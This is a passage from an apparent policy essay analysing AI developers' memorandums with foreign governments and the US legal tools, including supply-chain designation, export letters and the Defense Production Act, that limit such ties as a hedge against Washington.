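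OpenAI and Google DeepMind are useful comparisons because neither had such a break. Singapore signed with all three companies in 2026. Its digital ministry, MDDI, published *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) and *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) on the same day, 20 May. Anthropic announced its agreement on 14 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Anthropic also came after the others in South Korea. A Korean report on the aggregator HeadTopics lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the government's earlier partners, and the Indian news site LatestLY reported in March that Seoul wanted to broaden its engagement beyond OpenAI.

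| Date | Developer | Government | Main content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Anthropic | Singapore | Joint safety work before any MOU, including tests in four languages | The Business Times |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | United States | Safety research, access to models for testing | NIST |
| 13 February 2025 | Anthropic | Britain | Public services, safety research, economic data | UK government |
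| May 2025 | OpenAI | United Arab Emirates | Data centre built with G42 and other companies, Emirati investment in US sites | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Britain | Public services, infrastructure, information for AISI | UK government |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Britain | Priority access for testers and scientists, AI for schools and government | UK government |
| By March 2026 | OpenAI | South Korea | Cooperation on AI | LatestLY |
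| By March 2026 | Anthropic | Japan | Early access and information for the safety institute | Anthropic |
| 1 April 2026 | Anthropic | Australia | Safety research, economic data, data centres and energy | Australian Government |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | United States | Pre-release evaluations | NIST |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI | Singapore | Applied AI laboratory, more than S$300 million | MDDI |
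| 20 May 2026 | Google | Singapore | Public services, workforce, enterprise, security | MDDI |
| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | South Korea | Cooperation on AI research | HeadTopics |
| 17 June 2026 | Anthropic | South Korea | Cybersecurity, model tests in Korean | Anthropic |
| 14 October 2026 (announced) | Anthropic | Singapore | Model evaluation, incident response, adoption | CNA |

The table is surely incomplete, since OpenAI alone was seeking ten country partnerships. The numbers are so small that a single missing agreement could change the comparison.

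### Before and after the break with the Pentagon

Anthropic has five foreign agreements in the table, not counting the early work in Singapore. Two came before the break, assuming the Japanese one did, and three came after. The pace seems to have picked up, since the first two are spread over more than a year and the other three fall within eight months.

It could easily be chance that three of the five agreements came after the break with the Pentagon. If the five had fallen at random over the 22 months from January 2025 to October 2026, at least three would have landed in the eight months after the break about 26 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that Anthropic was no more likely to sign an agreement in 2026 than in 2025, which is implausible for a company growing so quickly. It was worth $183 billion in 2025, according to the Reuters reporter Fanny Potkin, and $380 billion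 by April 2026. By October it was preparing to go public at a value that might exceed $2 trillion. A company with more customers, staff and offices would sign more agreements even if the Pentagon had remained a satisfied customer.

The other developers also signed agreements with foreign governments, without having been punished. The table lists four for OpenAI and three for Google and its laboratory over the same period. OpenAI's are also larger. It pledged more than S$300 million (about $235 million) and roughly 200 jobs to Singapore, whereas Constantin notes that Anthropic announced neither a sum nor a headcount there. Anthropic signed in Seoul and Singapore after its competitors did, which is what we would expect from ordinary competition for government customers.

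Much of Anthropic's expansion was also under way before the break. According to Potkin's 2025 report, the company planned to open in Seoul in early 2026, was preparing offices in Tokyo and Bengaluru, and expected to add one in Australia. When Anthropic announced the Seoul office, it already said it looked forward to working closely with Korean government agencies. TechRepublic's *Anthropic opens Sydney office to support AI growth in APAC* (2026) dates the Sydney announcement to 11 March, days after the Pentagon's designation became an active threat, but the company attributed the office to demand from customers such as Canva and Commonwealth Bank. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had invested in Anthropic since September 2025 and led its February 2026 funding round, according to Asia News Network's *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore* (2026).

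South Korea is the case that most suggests a hedge, because Anthropic signed a memorandum there on 17 June, five days after the Commerce Department's export control directive. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had discussed cooperation with Bae Kyung-hoon, Korea's science minister, at an AI summit in India in February, and Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, describes the memorandum as a follow-up to that meeting. In mid-March a Korean official said that nobody had yet decided on a memorandum. *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*, a later article in Asia Business Daily, reports that Korean officials were asking Anthropic for information that would help them deal with security flaws before attackers found them. Korea therefore had its own reasons for an agreement, and these grew stronger once Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at finding such flaws.

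Anthropic's statements in Seoul are more informative than the date. According to the report on HeadTopics, the company told the Korean government that it would resolve the export controls by talking to Washington, and Ciauri said that it was explaining its position to American officials. Nothing in the report suggests that he asked Korea to intervene. He may have done so privately, but Anthropic publicly treated the restriction as a matter between itself and the US government.

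The terms changed only a little. The British memorandum of 2025 already covered safety research, economic data, support for start-ups and the AI supply chain. The Australian one covers all of these and goes further on physical infrastructure. Anthropic said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy across Australia, and the memorandum refers to making the country a "trusted regional hub". No other agreement Anthropic signed after the break comes as close to what Leicht recommended. But Anthropic was only exploring these investments, and OpenAI had already gone much further in Abu Dhabi with Trump's support.

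The Korean memorandum is narrower and concentrates on safety and cybersecurity. The Singaporean one gives the government no priority access to Anthropic's models before their commercial release. None of these agreements, as published or described, requires a government to side with Anthropic in a dispute, or requires Anthropic to keep supplying a country if Washington objects. Amodei signed the Australian memorandum himself, but he had also signed the British one, when the company had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon.

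Anthropic was meanwhile expanding its business with American government agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40 per cent discount for federal, state and local agencies through an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Earlier in October, Anthropic had promised $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, as its *Partnerships* records. The GSA announcement also said that weekly users of Anthropic's government product had increased about eightfold since February, but Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the usage figures. The discount and the donation, however, are commitments that a company trying to reduce its dependence on Washington would have little reason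 to make.

These facts don't rule out a hedge. Anthropic may have sped up existing plans or valued them more after February. It could also want American customers while looking for protection elsewhere. But foreign growth makes refusal easier only when it replaces domestic business, and Anthropic was trying to increase both.

### Britain's offer

Britain tried most openly to use Anthropic's quarrel with the US government to build closer ties with the company. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain's technology department had drawn up proposals for Anthropic, including a larger London office and a dual stock listing. Republic World's *Britain Woos Anthropic Expansion After US Defence Clash*, a Reuters report, adds that the prime minister's office supported the work and that officials would present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May.

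City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* gives more background. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had written to Amodei to invite the company to the city, promising a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain and had taken on Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister, as a senior adviser the year before. Britain had no developer of its own to match the top American ones, and officials had recently announced a £40 million state-backed research laboratory in response. OpenAI had no such dispute with the US government, but it had already committed to making London its largest research centre outside the United States.

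Britain's motive is clear, but there is little evidence about Anthropic's. A person familiar with the proposals called a dual listing in Britain and the United States "the dream", which suggests that London hoped to share the listing with New York rather than take it. By then Anthropic had begun preliminary talks with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley about an offering that might come in October. None of the reports says that Anthropic had asked for a London listing or agreed to one. By mid-October the company had still not gone public anywhere.

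A London listing would have been a limited hedge. It would have given British investors a direct stake in the company and British regulators authority over its disclosures. But Anthropic would still have been an American company, also listed in the United States and subject to the same export law. If Anthropic was looking for protection in the spring of 2026, Britain's offer of support was about as explicit as a developer could expect, but the new agreements it announced over the next few months were with South Korea and Singapore.

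### The "countries plan"

The best-documented case of a developer considering how to play governments against one another is OpenAI's in 2017, long before any of these agreements. The *New Yorker* described it in a 2026 article about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* recounts that Page Hedley, an adviser on policy and ethics, had suggested ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman, one of the company's leaders, reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. People inside the company came to call this the "countries plan".

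Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and added that this made it "kind of dangerous" for a country not to pay. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two governments might both prefer that neither of them paid OpenAI. But if one pays, the other risks falling behind in a technology that might decide wars, so it pays too. Both have then paid OpenAI without gaining an advantage over each other.

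According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI called the story's description "ridiculous" and said that people had at most discussed, at a high level, frameworks that might encourage cooperation between nations. The *New Yorker* says that it reviewed documents from the time and that the plan was popular with executives, who abandoned it only after employees talked of quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, so his account calls for some caution, but Hedley and an unnamed junior researcher also described the discussions.

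Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, gave an earlier version of the story in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had heard "from multiple people" of a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. Al-Sibai reported the claim in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. It adds little independent support because it was second-hand, and Aschenbrenner's sources may have been describing the same discussions as the *New Yorker*'s.

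The aim in all these accounts was money. Nobody describes Brockman as worried that the US government would turn against OpenAI, which was then a small non-profit. Funding from several governments would have made OpenAI less dependent on each of them, so the plan might have worked as a hedge. But selling the technology to Russia or China would also have given the US government a strong reason to shut OpenAI down. Altman, meanwhile, was seeking money from the US government. Landymore reports that from 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep up. One official who looked into the claim concluded it was a sales pitch.

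The episode is therefore weak evidence about the agreements of 2025 and 2026, but it does show that people at a leading developer had considered that a company could exploit competition between governments. OpenAI for Countries reverses an important part of the earlier plan. OpenAI now seeks foreign partners with the US government's help and excludes the rival powers that the plan would have courted.

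### What executives have said about motive

No executive at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind gives protection from the US government as a reason for a foreign tie in any of these announcements, agreements or interviews. This is only modest evidence that they have no such motive, because an executive who wanted a hedge would be foolish to announce it. Doing so would invite the punishment the hedge was meant to soften, and might alarm investors just before a stock offering.

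Where the companies put people and research is better evidence, because it is hard to fake. Leicht himself says his plan would fail if developers kept all their leading work in America. Ciauri said in October that Anthropic had no current plans to put core research in Singapore, though this could change as the company assessed local talent. The jobs it advertised there included sales, tax, payroll and accounting, along with a regional research economist. A company needs these jobs to sell and run its product in a region, but they would do little to help it keep developing its models if Washington intervened.

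Mann did say that Anthropic was working "as quickly as we can" to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore. Customers have their own reasons to want this, though it could also be read as an attempt to place valuable technology outside the United States. In Korea, for example, Hanwha Solutions uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service because it has to keep its data in the region. A developer that wants such customers has to run its models near them, whatever it thinks of its own government.

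## Why the host state may be able to cancel any foreign tie

On the futility view, a model on a server in Singapore is no safer from the US government than one on a server in Virginia, because the company that supplies it still has its chips, its investors and most of its staff in the United States. Hosting the model in Singapore may still satisfy a local bank's data rules. Leicht wants developers to spread across several countries, but he provides much of the evidence for the futility view because he had to explain why no developer could simply leave.

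### Computing power and capital

Leicht thinks the Europeans who hoped to attract Anthropic in March 2026 mistook it for an ordinary software company, which can move wherever its engineers want to live. He describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at Project Rainier, a 2.2-gigawatt campus, with more capacity from Google's cloud and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, had roughly 57,000 accelerators, the type of chip used for AI.

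That is a ratio of about 17.5 to 1, though the comparison is rough because it leaves out any chips European companies own and counts chips of different power as equal. Leicht's phrase "orders of magnitude short" overstates a gap of that size. But Anthropic would need more than its Trainium2 chips to keep up with OpenAI, and European scientists are already using the public machines.

Planned European sites would come too late. The most ambitious, FluidStack's French supercomputer, would have less than half of Rainier's power and had only reached the stage of a memorandum of understanding. The EU's proposed "AI Gigafactories" would not operate before 2028. The allies were no better placed in June. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that the United States and China then had 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

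Anthropic would also have trouble raising as much money elsewhere. American capital markets are deeper, and Leicht thought the company badly wanted to be the first big AI developer to go public, since the first would attract investors who had no other way to invest directly in AI. If it moved, it would have to reassure underwriters and investors again, and he expected a lukewarm London listing in late 2027, after OpenAI's. Anthropic also believed that the AI race was entering its decisive stage, so it was unlikely to accept even a temporary setback.

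The argument about capital is weaker than the one about chips. Singapore's GIC led Anthropic's February funding round while the company stayed in San Francisco, so foreign investors will put large sums into a developer they like. A company that relocated would lose time and probably get a worse price for its shares. It couldn't get enough of the chips it needs anywhere else.

Anthropic also couldn't count on being able to use its American chips if it left the United States. Leicht expects the Trump administration would use export controls to stop a departed company from taking the chips abroad or using them remotely, even through an American subsidiary. Officials had already punished Anthropic when it wasn't trying to leave, and he thinks they would go further if it tried to.

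### Why a public offer adds no leverage

Leicht argues that an allied government's offer of relocation would have given Anthropic no leverage because the administration knew the company couldn't leave. Some supporters of relocation hoped such an offer would help Anthropic even if the company never accepted it. Employees often get a raise this way by showing their employer a competitor's offer, but the employer gives way only if the employee might really leave.

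But the offer could have done harm. If it became a big story, Anthropic would have to reject it publicly and convincingly to avoid further retaliation, and that would make it harder for allies to propose something more modest later.

This objection applies less to Britain's proposals of the following month, because Anthropic could have accepted them without moving. The publicity was still the kind Leicht had warned about.

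### Supply-chain designation

Two American statutes allow the government to exclude a company as a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic on 3 March. The narrower one, 10 USC 3252, is a defence procurement law that lets the Pentagon keep a company out of contracts for its most sensitive information systems, which the law and policy site Just Security lists as those for intelligence, command and control, and weapons. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, explains that the Pentagon doesn't have to give the company notice or a chance to respond. But it may use the law only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

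The government's lawyers conceded in court that this statute covers little. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, they agreed that a defence contractor could still use Claude Code, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. They also confirmed that contractors would not lose their Pentagon work for using Anthropic's products in other work.

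The other statute, 41 USC 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and goes further. Contractors may not use a designated company's products "as part of the performance" of a covered contract, even if they never deliver those products to the government. They must look for such use, report it within three business days of finding it, and submit a plan to address it within ten. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas section 4713 refers to "any person". Duffy found only one earlier public use of the 2018 law, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

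Neither statute covers Anthropic's sales to a foreign government, or to a foreign company that does no work for the Pentagon. A European arms maker with Pentagon contracts presumably couldn't use Claude for that work, but it could use Claude for its own country's army. Because this kind of punishment falls almost entirely on a developer's domestic business, foreign customers are the developer's best protection against it.

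Hegseth's original announcement would have done much more damage. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Duffy counts Amazon and Google among the affected companies, and both supply Anthropic's computing power. If they had taken the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost machines that serve its customers both in the US and abroad. Duffy notes that neither statute authorises such a ban, but the announcement shows how a state can disrupt a developer's foreign business through its suppliers, without having any power over the foreign customers.

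### Export control by private letter

Export law reaches foreign customers more directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. BIS can confidentially notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before June.

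The June letter went well beyond the regulation it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by people or entities from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreign nationals, including companies incorporated outside the United States, and did not specify the military-intelligence uses. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Anthropic could plausibly have replied that the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation.

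The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns clients that they may have to control any internal tool or autonomous agent that sends requests to a restricted model, as well as people who log in directly. A foreign ministry that had built such a model into its own software would lose access just as an individual user would.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and withdrew both models within hours, although the letter's legality was in doubt. It withdrew them for Americans too, because it could not reliably tell users apart by nationality.

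The restriction in Commerce's letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein observes that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government, and would make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad. Moving those employees to a foreign office would not solve the problem, because they would need the model there, and sending it would be an ordinary export.

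### Is using a model an export?

Whether Commerce had the authority to do all this depends on what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, are the clearest case. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But they stay on the developer's servers when customers use the model through an interface, so a control on weights wouldn't reach ordinary users.
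- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example instructions for a cyberattack, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items.
- Access to the running model might itself be an export, whatever the user asks. This is the reading that the June restriction required, and it is the most disputed.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that access to a model isn't an export under the deemed-export rule, which requires the "release" of a technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay also rejects the theory about dangerous answers as a basis for this order, because Commerce restricted the models themselves and never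 said which answers it meant.

The government's best reply is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities that way, access begins to resemble a transfer of the model. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, which is the version a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more. The analogy seems sound as a reading of the present rules, though it doesn't settle whether the rules are wise.

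In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. Commerce nevertheless acted as though it did. When Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June, he wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for "deemed exports and reexports" to listed organisations and their foreign employees (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). That exemption makes sense only if the ban was valid.

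Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such decisions can come to work like a rule that nobody debated. He is also concerned about whether such a rule would restrict only models that give an adversary something new, or any model with a sensitive ability, even if competing models have it too. Almost every frontier model has some such ability, so under the broader test a developer could lose its foreign customers at nearly any launch. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the June directive in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026).

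Where a developer should put its servers depends partly on whether using a model counts as exporting it. If it does, the US government can cut off foreign customers wherever the servers are. If only transferring the weights counts, a customer in Paris can use a model hosted in Virginia without involving export law, but running the same model in a French data centre requires sending the weights across a border. On this narrower reading, building abroad would give export officials more authority over the developer. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that put weights on the control list, so such a transfer doesn't need a licence by default, but the government could require one overnight by private letter.

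The same dispute bears on Leicht's claim that Washington could easily deny a departed developer the use of American chips. Controls on shipping the chips abroad are well established. The government's authority to restrict remote use is less certain, because renting computing power over the internet resembles the cloud services that BIS has treated as outside its rules. The government might eventually lose a legal challenge, but a developer that went without computing power for a year in the meantime might not recover.

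### The Defense Production Act

Three days before he announced the designation, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with a different law, the Defense Production Act. The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government regularly uses it to put its own orders, including orders for software, ahead of a supplier's other contracts. The president can also make companies accept contracts and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities", but presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

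It is unclear whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't already sell. The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

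An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, since the retrained model looks much more like a new product. The order might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat training a model as expression. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to use a weaker law to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in New York refused to order it.

The US government's routine power to have its orders filled first may matter most to foreign customers. If a developer is short of computing power, an American order that takes priority over "any other contract" could leave a foreign government waiting for a service it has already paid for. The foreign contract would remain in force, but the developer would have a lawful reason to perform it late.

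Most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend them by five years. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump used part of the Act to support oil production on 22 October, so at least part of it was still in force. The part he used offers financial incentives and does not compel anyone.

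The threat can work even if the law is uncertain. Failing to comply with an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects Anthropic to obey one under protest and go to court at once. He writes that Hegseth only needed the threat to be credible enough to change the company's behaviour. But Anthropic refused, and Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that the administration apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation.

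### Developers that bargain alone

A developer may also give in because it negotiates alone. In her RUSI commentary, Hurel argues that negotiating alone leaves developers open to capture, by which she means a government can shape what they offer. Developers have no shared standard for who gets access to a model, at what stage and on what terms, so Washington can deal with each of them separately. A company that has just been through a supply-chain designation can hardly refuse the "voluntary" preview in the June executive order. Competitors have little reason to support that company, since a company the government trusts may win more federal contracts.

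The events of February fit this argument. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement soon after Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI said it had secured all the safeguards that Anthropic wanted, so its deal doesn't show that the Pentagon could get any terms it liked from a competitor. But the Pentagon did have another supplier, so it had less to lose by punishing Anthropic.

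Hurel wants developers, governments and independent testers to agree on levels of access and to publish the criteria that trigger a review. She also wants limits on how long access lasts. The executive order mentions thirty days of access before release, and she asks whether a cybersecurity review needs that long or whether thirty was just the number the parties could agree on. A developer with a published standard could answer that question and refuse to give more. She concedes that a standard would not remove the pressure and that standards bodies are slow, so she would start with minimal disclosure rules and a common vocabulary.

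Foreign testing bodies may be more useful for writing such a standard than for protecting a single developer. An agreement with AISI does not stop the American government from favouring that developer's competitors. A favourable test may not help much either. According to CEPA, a Washington think-tank, both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and the Commerce Department restricted it anyway. Under a shared standard, officials would at least have had to explain what the reviews had missed.

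### Courts

The most obvious reply to the futility view is that American courts can overrule the American government. Anthropic has had mixed results in court. A California court struck down its supply chain risk designation under section 3252 in the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), but a month later a Washington appeals court upheld the one under section 4713. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone involved.

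Winning these cases restores domestic business but doesn't reduce the host state's reach. A ruling that using a model isn't an export would reduce it a great deal, at least for models on American servers. But Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington court read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. A court might do the same in an export case. Congress could also change the law, as the House has already voted to do.

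Courts are slow compared with the pace of these disputes. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, which is fast, but the judge suspended it for a week so that the government could appeal. The June export controls lasted only 18 days. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services. An AI developer could make the same promise, but its customers might still have no service until a judge ruled.

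A developer may also do better in court if it has kept its business in the United States. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the California court doubted the government's claim of urgency partly because Anthropic was "a domestic company with a significant federal contracting business". A developer that had moved much of its work abroad as a hedge against Washington would fit that description less well.

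### The host state's dependence

The government also needed Anthropic. The armed forces and intelligence agencies used Claude extensively, and Hegseth gave his own department six months to stop using it. A defence official had already complained to Axios that Anthropic's tools would be hard to disentangle. According to the California court, the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with the company immediately after acting against it, and the government later discussed using Mythos in sensitive work.

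A government that depends on a developer is less likely to punish it, but still has the power to do so. This protection comes from domestic sales, so a developer that neglected its American government customers to build up foreign ones would lose some of it. The protection also weakens as the government finds other suppliers, and the Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September for ending its use of Anthropic. A government that badly needs a product may even have more reason to seize control of it, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests.

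The United States depends on foreign buyers too. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls deprive companies of money for their next products and encourage customers to develop alternatives. He says this happened with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle the June dispute quickly because a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI.

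Pressure of this kind makes officials less likely to use export controls for political ends, but it is less effective if they think a model is dangerous. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Even if he is right, European customers lost access to the models.

### Assets abroad

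Of these protections, only assets in other countries could let a developer reduce the host state's reach by its own decision. Leicht values such assets mainly because they help the local government enforce its contracts, and he extends that point from data centres to staff, stock listings and intellectual property. But they reduce the host state's reach only if they can keep earning money without Washington's permission.

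A foreign data centre can stay in use if the developer rents it out or runs models there that no order covers. But if the developer trained its newest model in America, it has to send the weights abroad, and American officials assert that export law still applies to them after they leave the country. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the terms "reexport" and "in-country transfer", which refer to moving an item between foreign countries or within one.

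A model trained by local staff in an allied country would not need that first transfer, which is why Leicht emphasizes letting developers train abroad. But an American parent company would still own the model, and Washington could still give the parent orders. To escape those orders, the foreign subsidiary would have to own its models and be able to run and improve them without the parent's help. It would then be nearly a separate company, facing the same shortage of chips and capital that kept the parent from leaving America.

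## The charge that a developer with several government partners is disloyal or answers to no one

A foreign subsidiary that owned its models and could improve them without American permission would protect a developer from the US government better than any existing agreement does. It would also give the government good reasons to object. Officials might fear that the technology would leak, think that an elected government rather than a company should decide how the country uses it, or suspect the company of gathering power for itself. A foreign tie that justifies one of these worries may not justify the others.

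### Secrecy

A model that can break into computer networks is a strategic technology, and every foreign partner adds people who could misuse it or leak what they learn. The risk depends on what the partner receives. A data centre that runs the model has to hold its weights. A government tester can work without them by sending prompts, but still learns what the model can do and perhaps how to get round its safeguards.

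The risk of theft weakens Leicht's case for spreading data centres across several countries. A developer with many sites is less likely to lose them all, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, and the thefts are independent, a developer with five sites has a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one theft that year.

Part of this objection is about the number of copies, since the chance would be the same if all five sites were in Texas. At a foreign site, the local government could also seize the machines, and the US government can't vet the guards. These added risks are a serious objection to putting weights in a country with poor security or close ties to China, but a weak objection to a testing agreement with Britain, whose institute has shared its results with the American one.

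### Who decides

The democratic objection is that voters choose a government to decide how the country defends itself, and a company should not overrule it. In *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, a Fortune commentary, Minevich (2026) wrote that "No one elected Dario Amodei and we don't let Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine". He thought law and Pentagon policy already dealt with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was demanding a veto over things the military wasn't supposed to do anyway.

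A contractual limit amounts to a veto only if the government can't buy the same thing elsewhere. Minevich describes Claude as the only frontier model then running on classified military networks, which would have made Anthropic's refusal hard to work around for a while. But Hegseth told the company on 24 February that he "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If Hegseth was right, he could avoid Anthropic's limits by changing suppliers.

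The best evidence for the charge is Emil Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. Officers who had to call a company during an emergency would depend on its permission. Anthropic was offering exceptions to a ban already in its terms. An elected government could still reasonably refuse to buy on such terms, but that doesn't mean it may punish the seller.

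Foreign ties can help a developer withstand the consequences of refusing its own government's demands. Supporters of the protection view value the ties for this reason, and they disagree with those who make the disloyalty charge mainly about what the developer will be refusing. Those who fear that a president might order a developer to help him break the law want the company to be able to say no. Those who expect mostly lawful demands from a government that voters chose see the company as escaping democratic control. Both descriptions could fit the same foreign contract, because no one can write a contract that protects the developer only when its refusal is justified.

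### Playing governments against each other

A company that several governments want can also use their competition to enrich itself. Suppose a data centre is worth 100 to a country in jobs and taxes, and the developer would build it for concessions worth at least 20. A government negotiating alone might settle halfway, at 60. Two governments that value the project equally could bid each other up to almost 100, leaving the developer with nearly all the benefit.

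OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed something like this in 2017, with world powers as the bidders. Leicht's plan carries a milder version of the same danger, because he wants allies to offer much the same inducements that a company interested only in money would ask for. The ties that protect a developer from Washington would therefore also give it bargaining power over the allies. For example, if Britain badly wanted OpenAI to revive the data centre project it dropped, the government would be tempted to give way on copyright and energy prices.

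Hurel warns that developers weaken themselves by negotiating alone, and the same is true of governments. Allies could agree on common testing terms or a limit on tax breaks, so that no developer could use one government's offer to get better terms from another. The memorandums signed so far carry little of this risk. Britain and Australia both ruled out any preference in procurement, and Singapore signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Large data centre deals are more worrying, because a government has much more to lose if the company leaves.

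### What officials accused Anthropic of

All of these objections could apply to Anthropic, which had memorandums with several governments. Since 2025, American officials have accused the company of many things but have rarely raised these objections.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, began the public quarrel in October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* quotes his charge that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulators to its own advantage, so Sacks presumably meant that Anthropic was frightening people about AI to obtain rules that suited it. His charge resembles the worry about corporate power, but it concerned American regulation. Days later he accused the company of positioning itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". The two sides disagreed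 over whether Congress should stop American states from regulating AI. Anthropic supported California's efforts to regulate it, so the other government in this dispute was an American state, not a foreign country.

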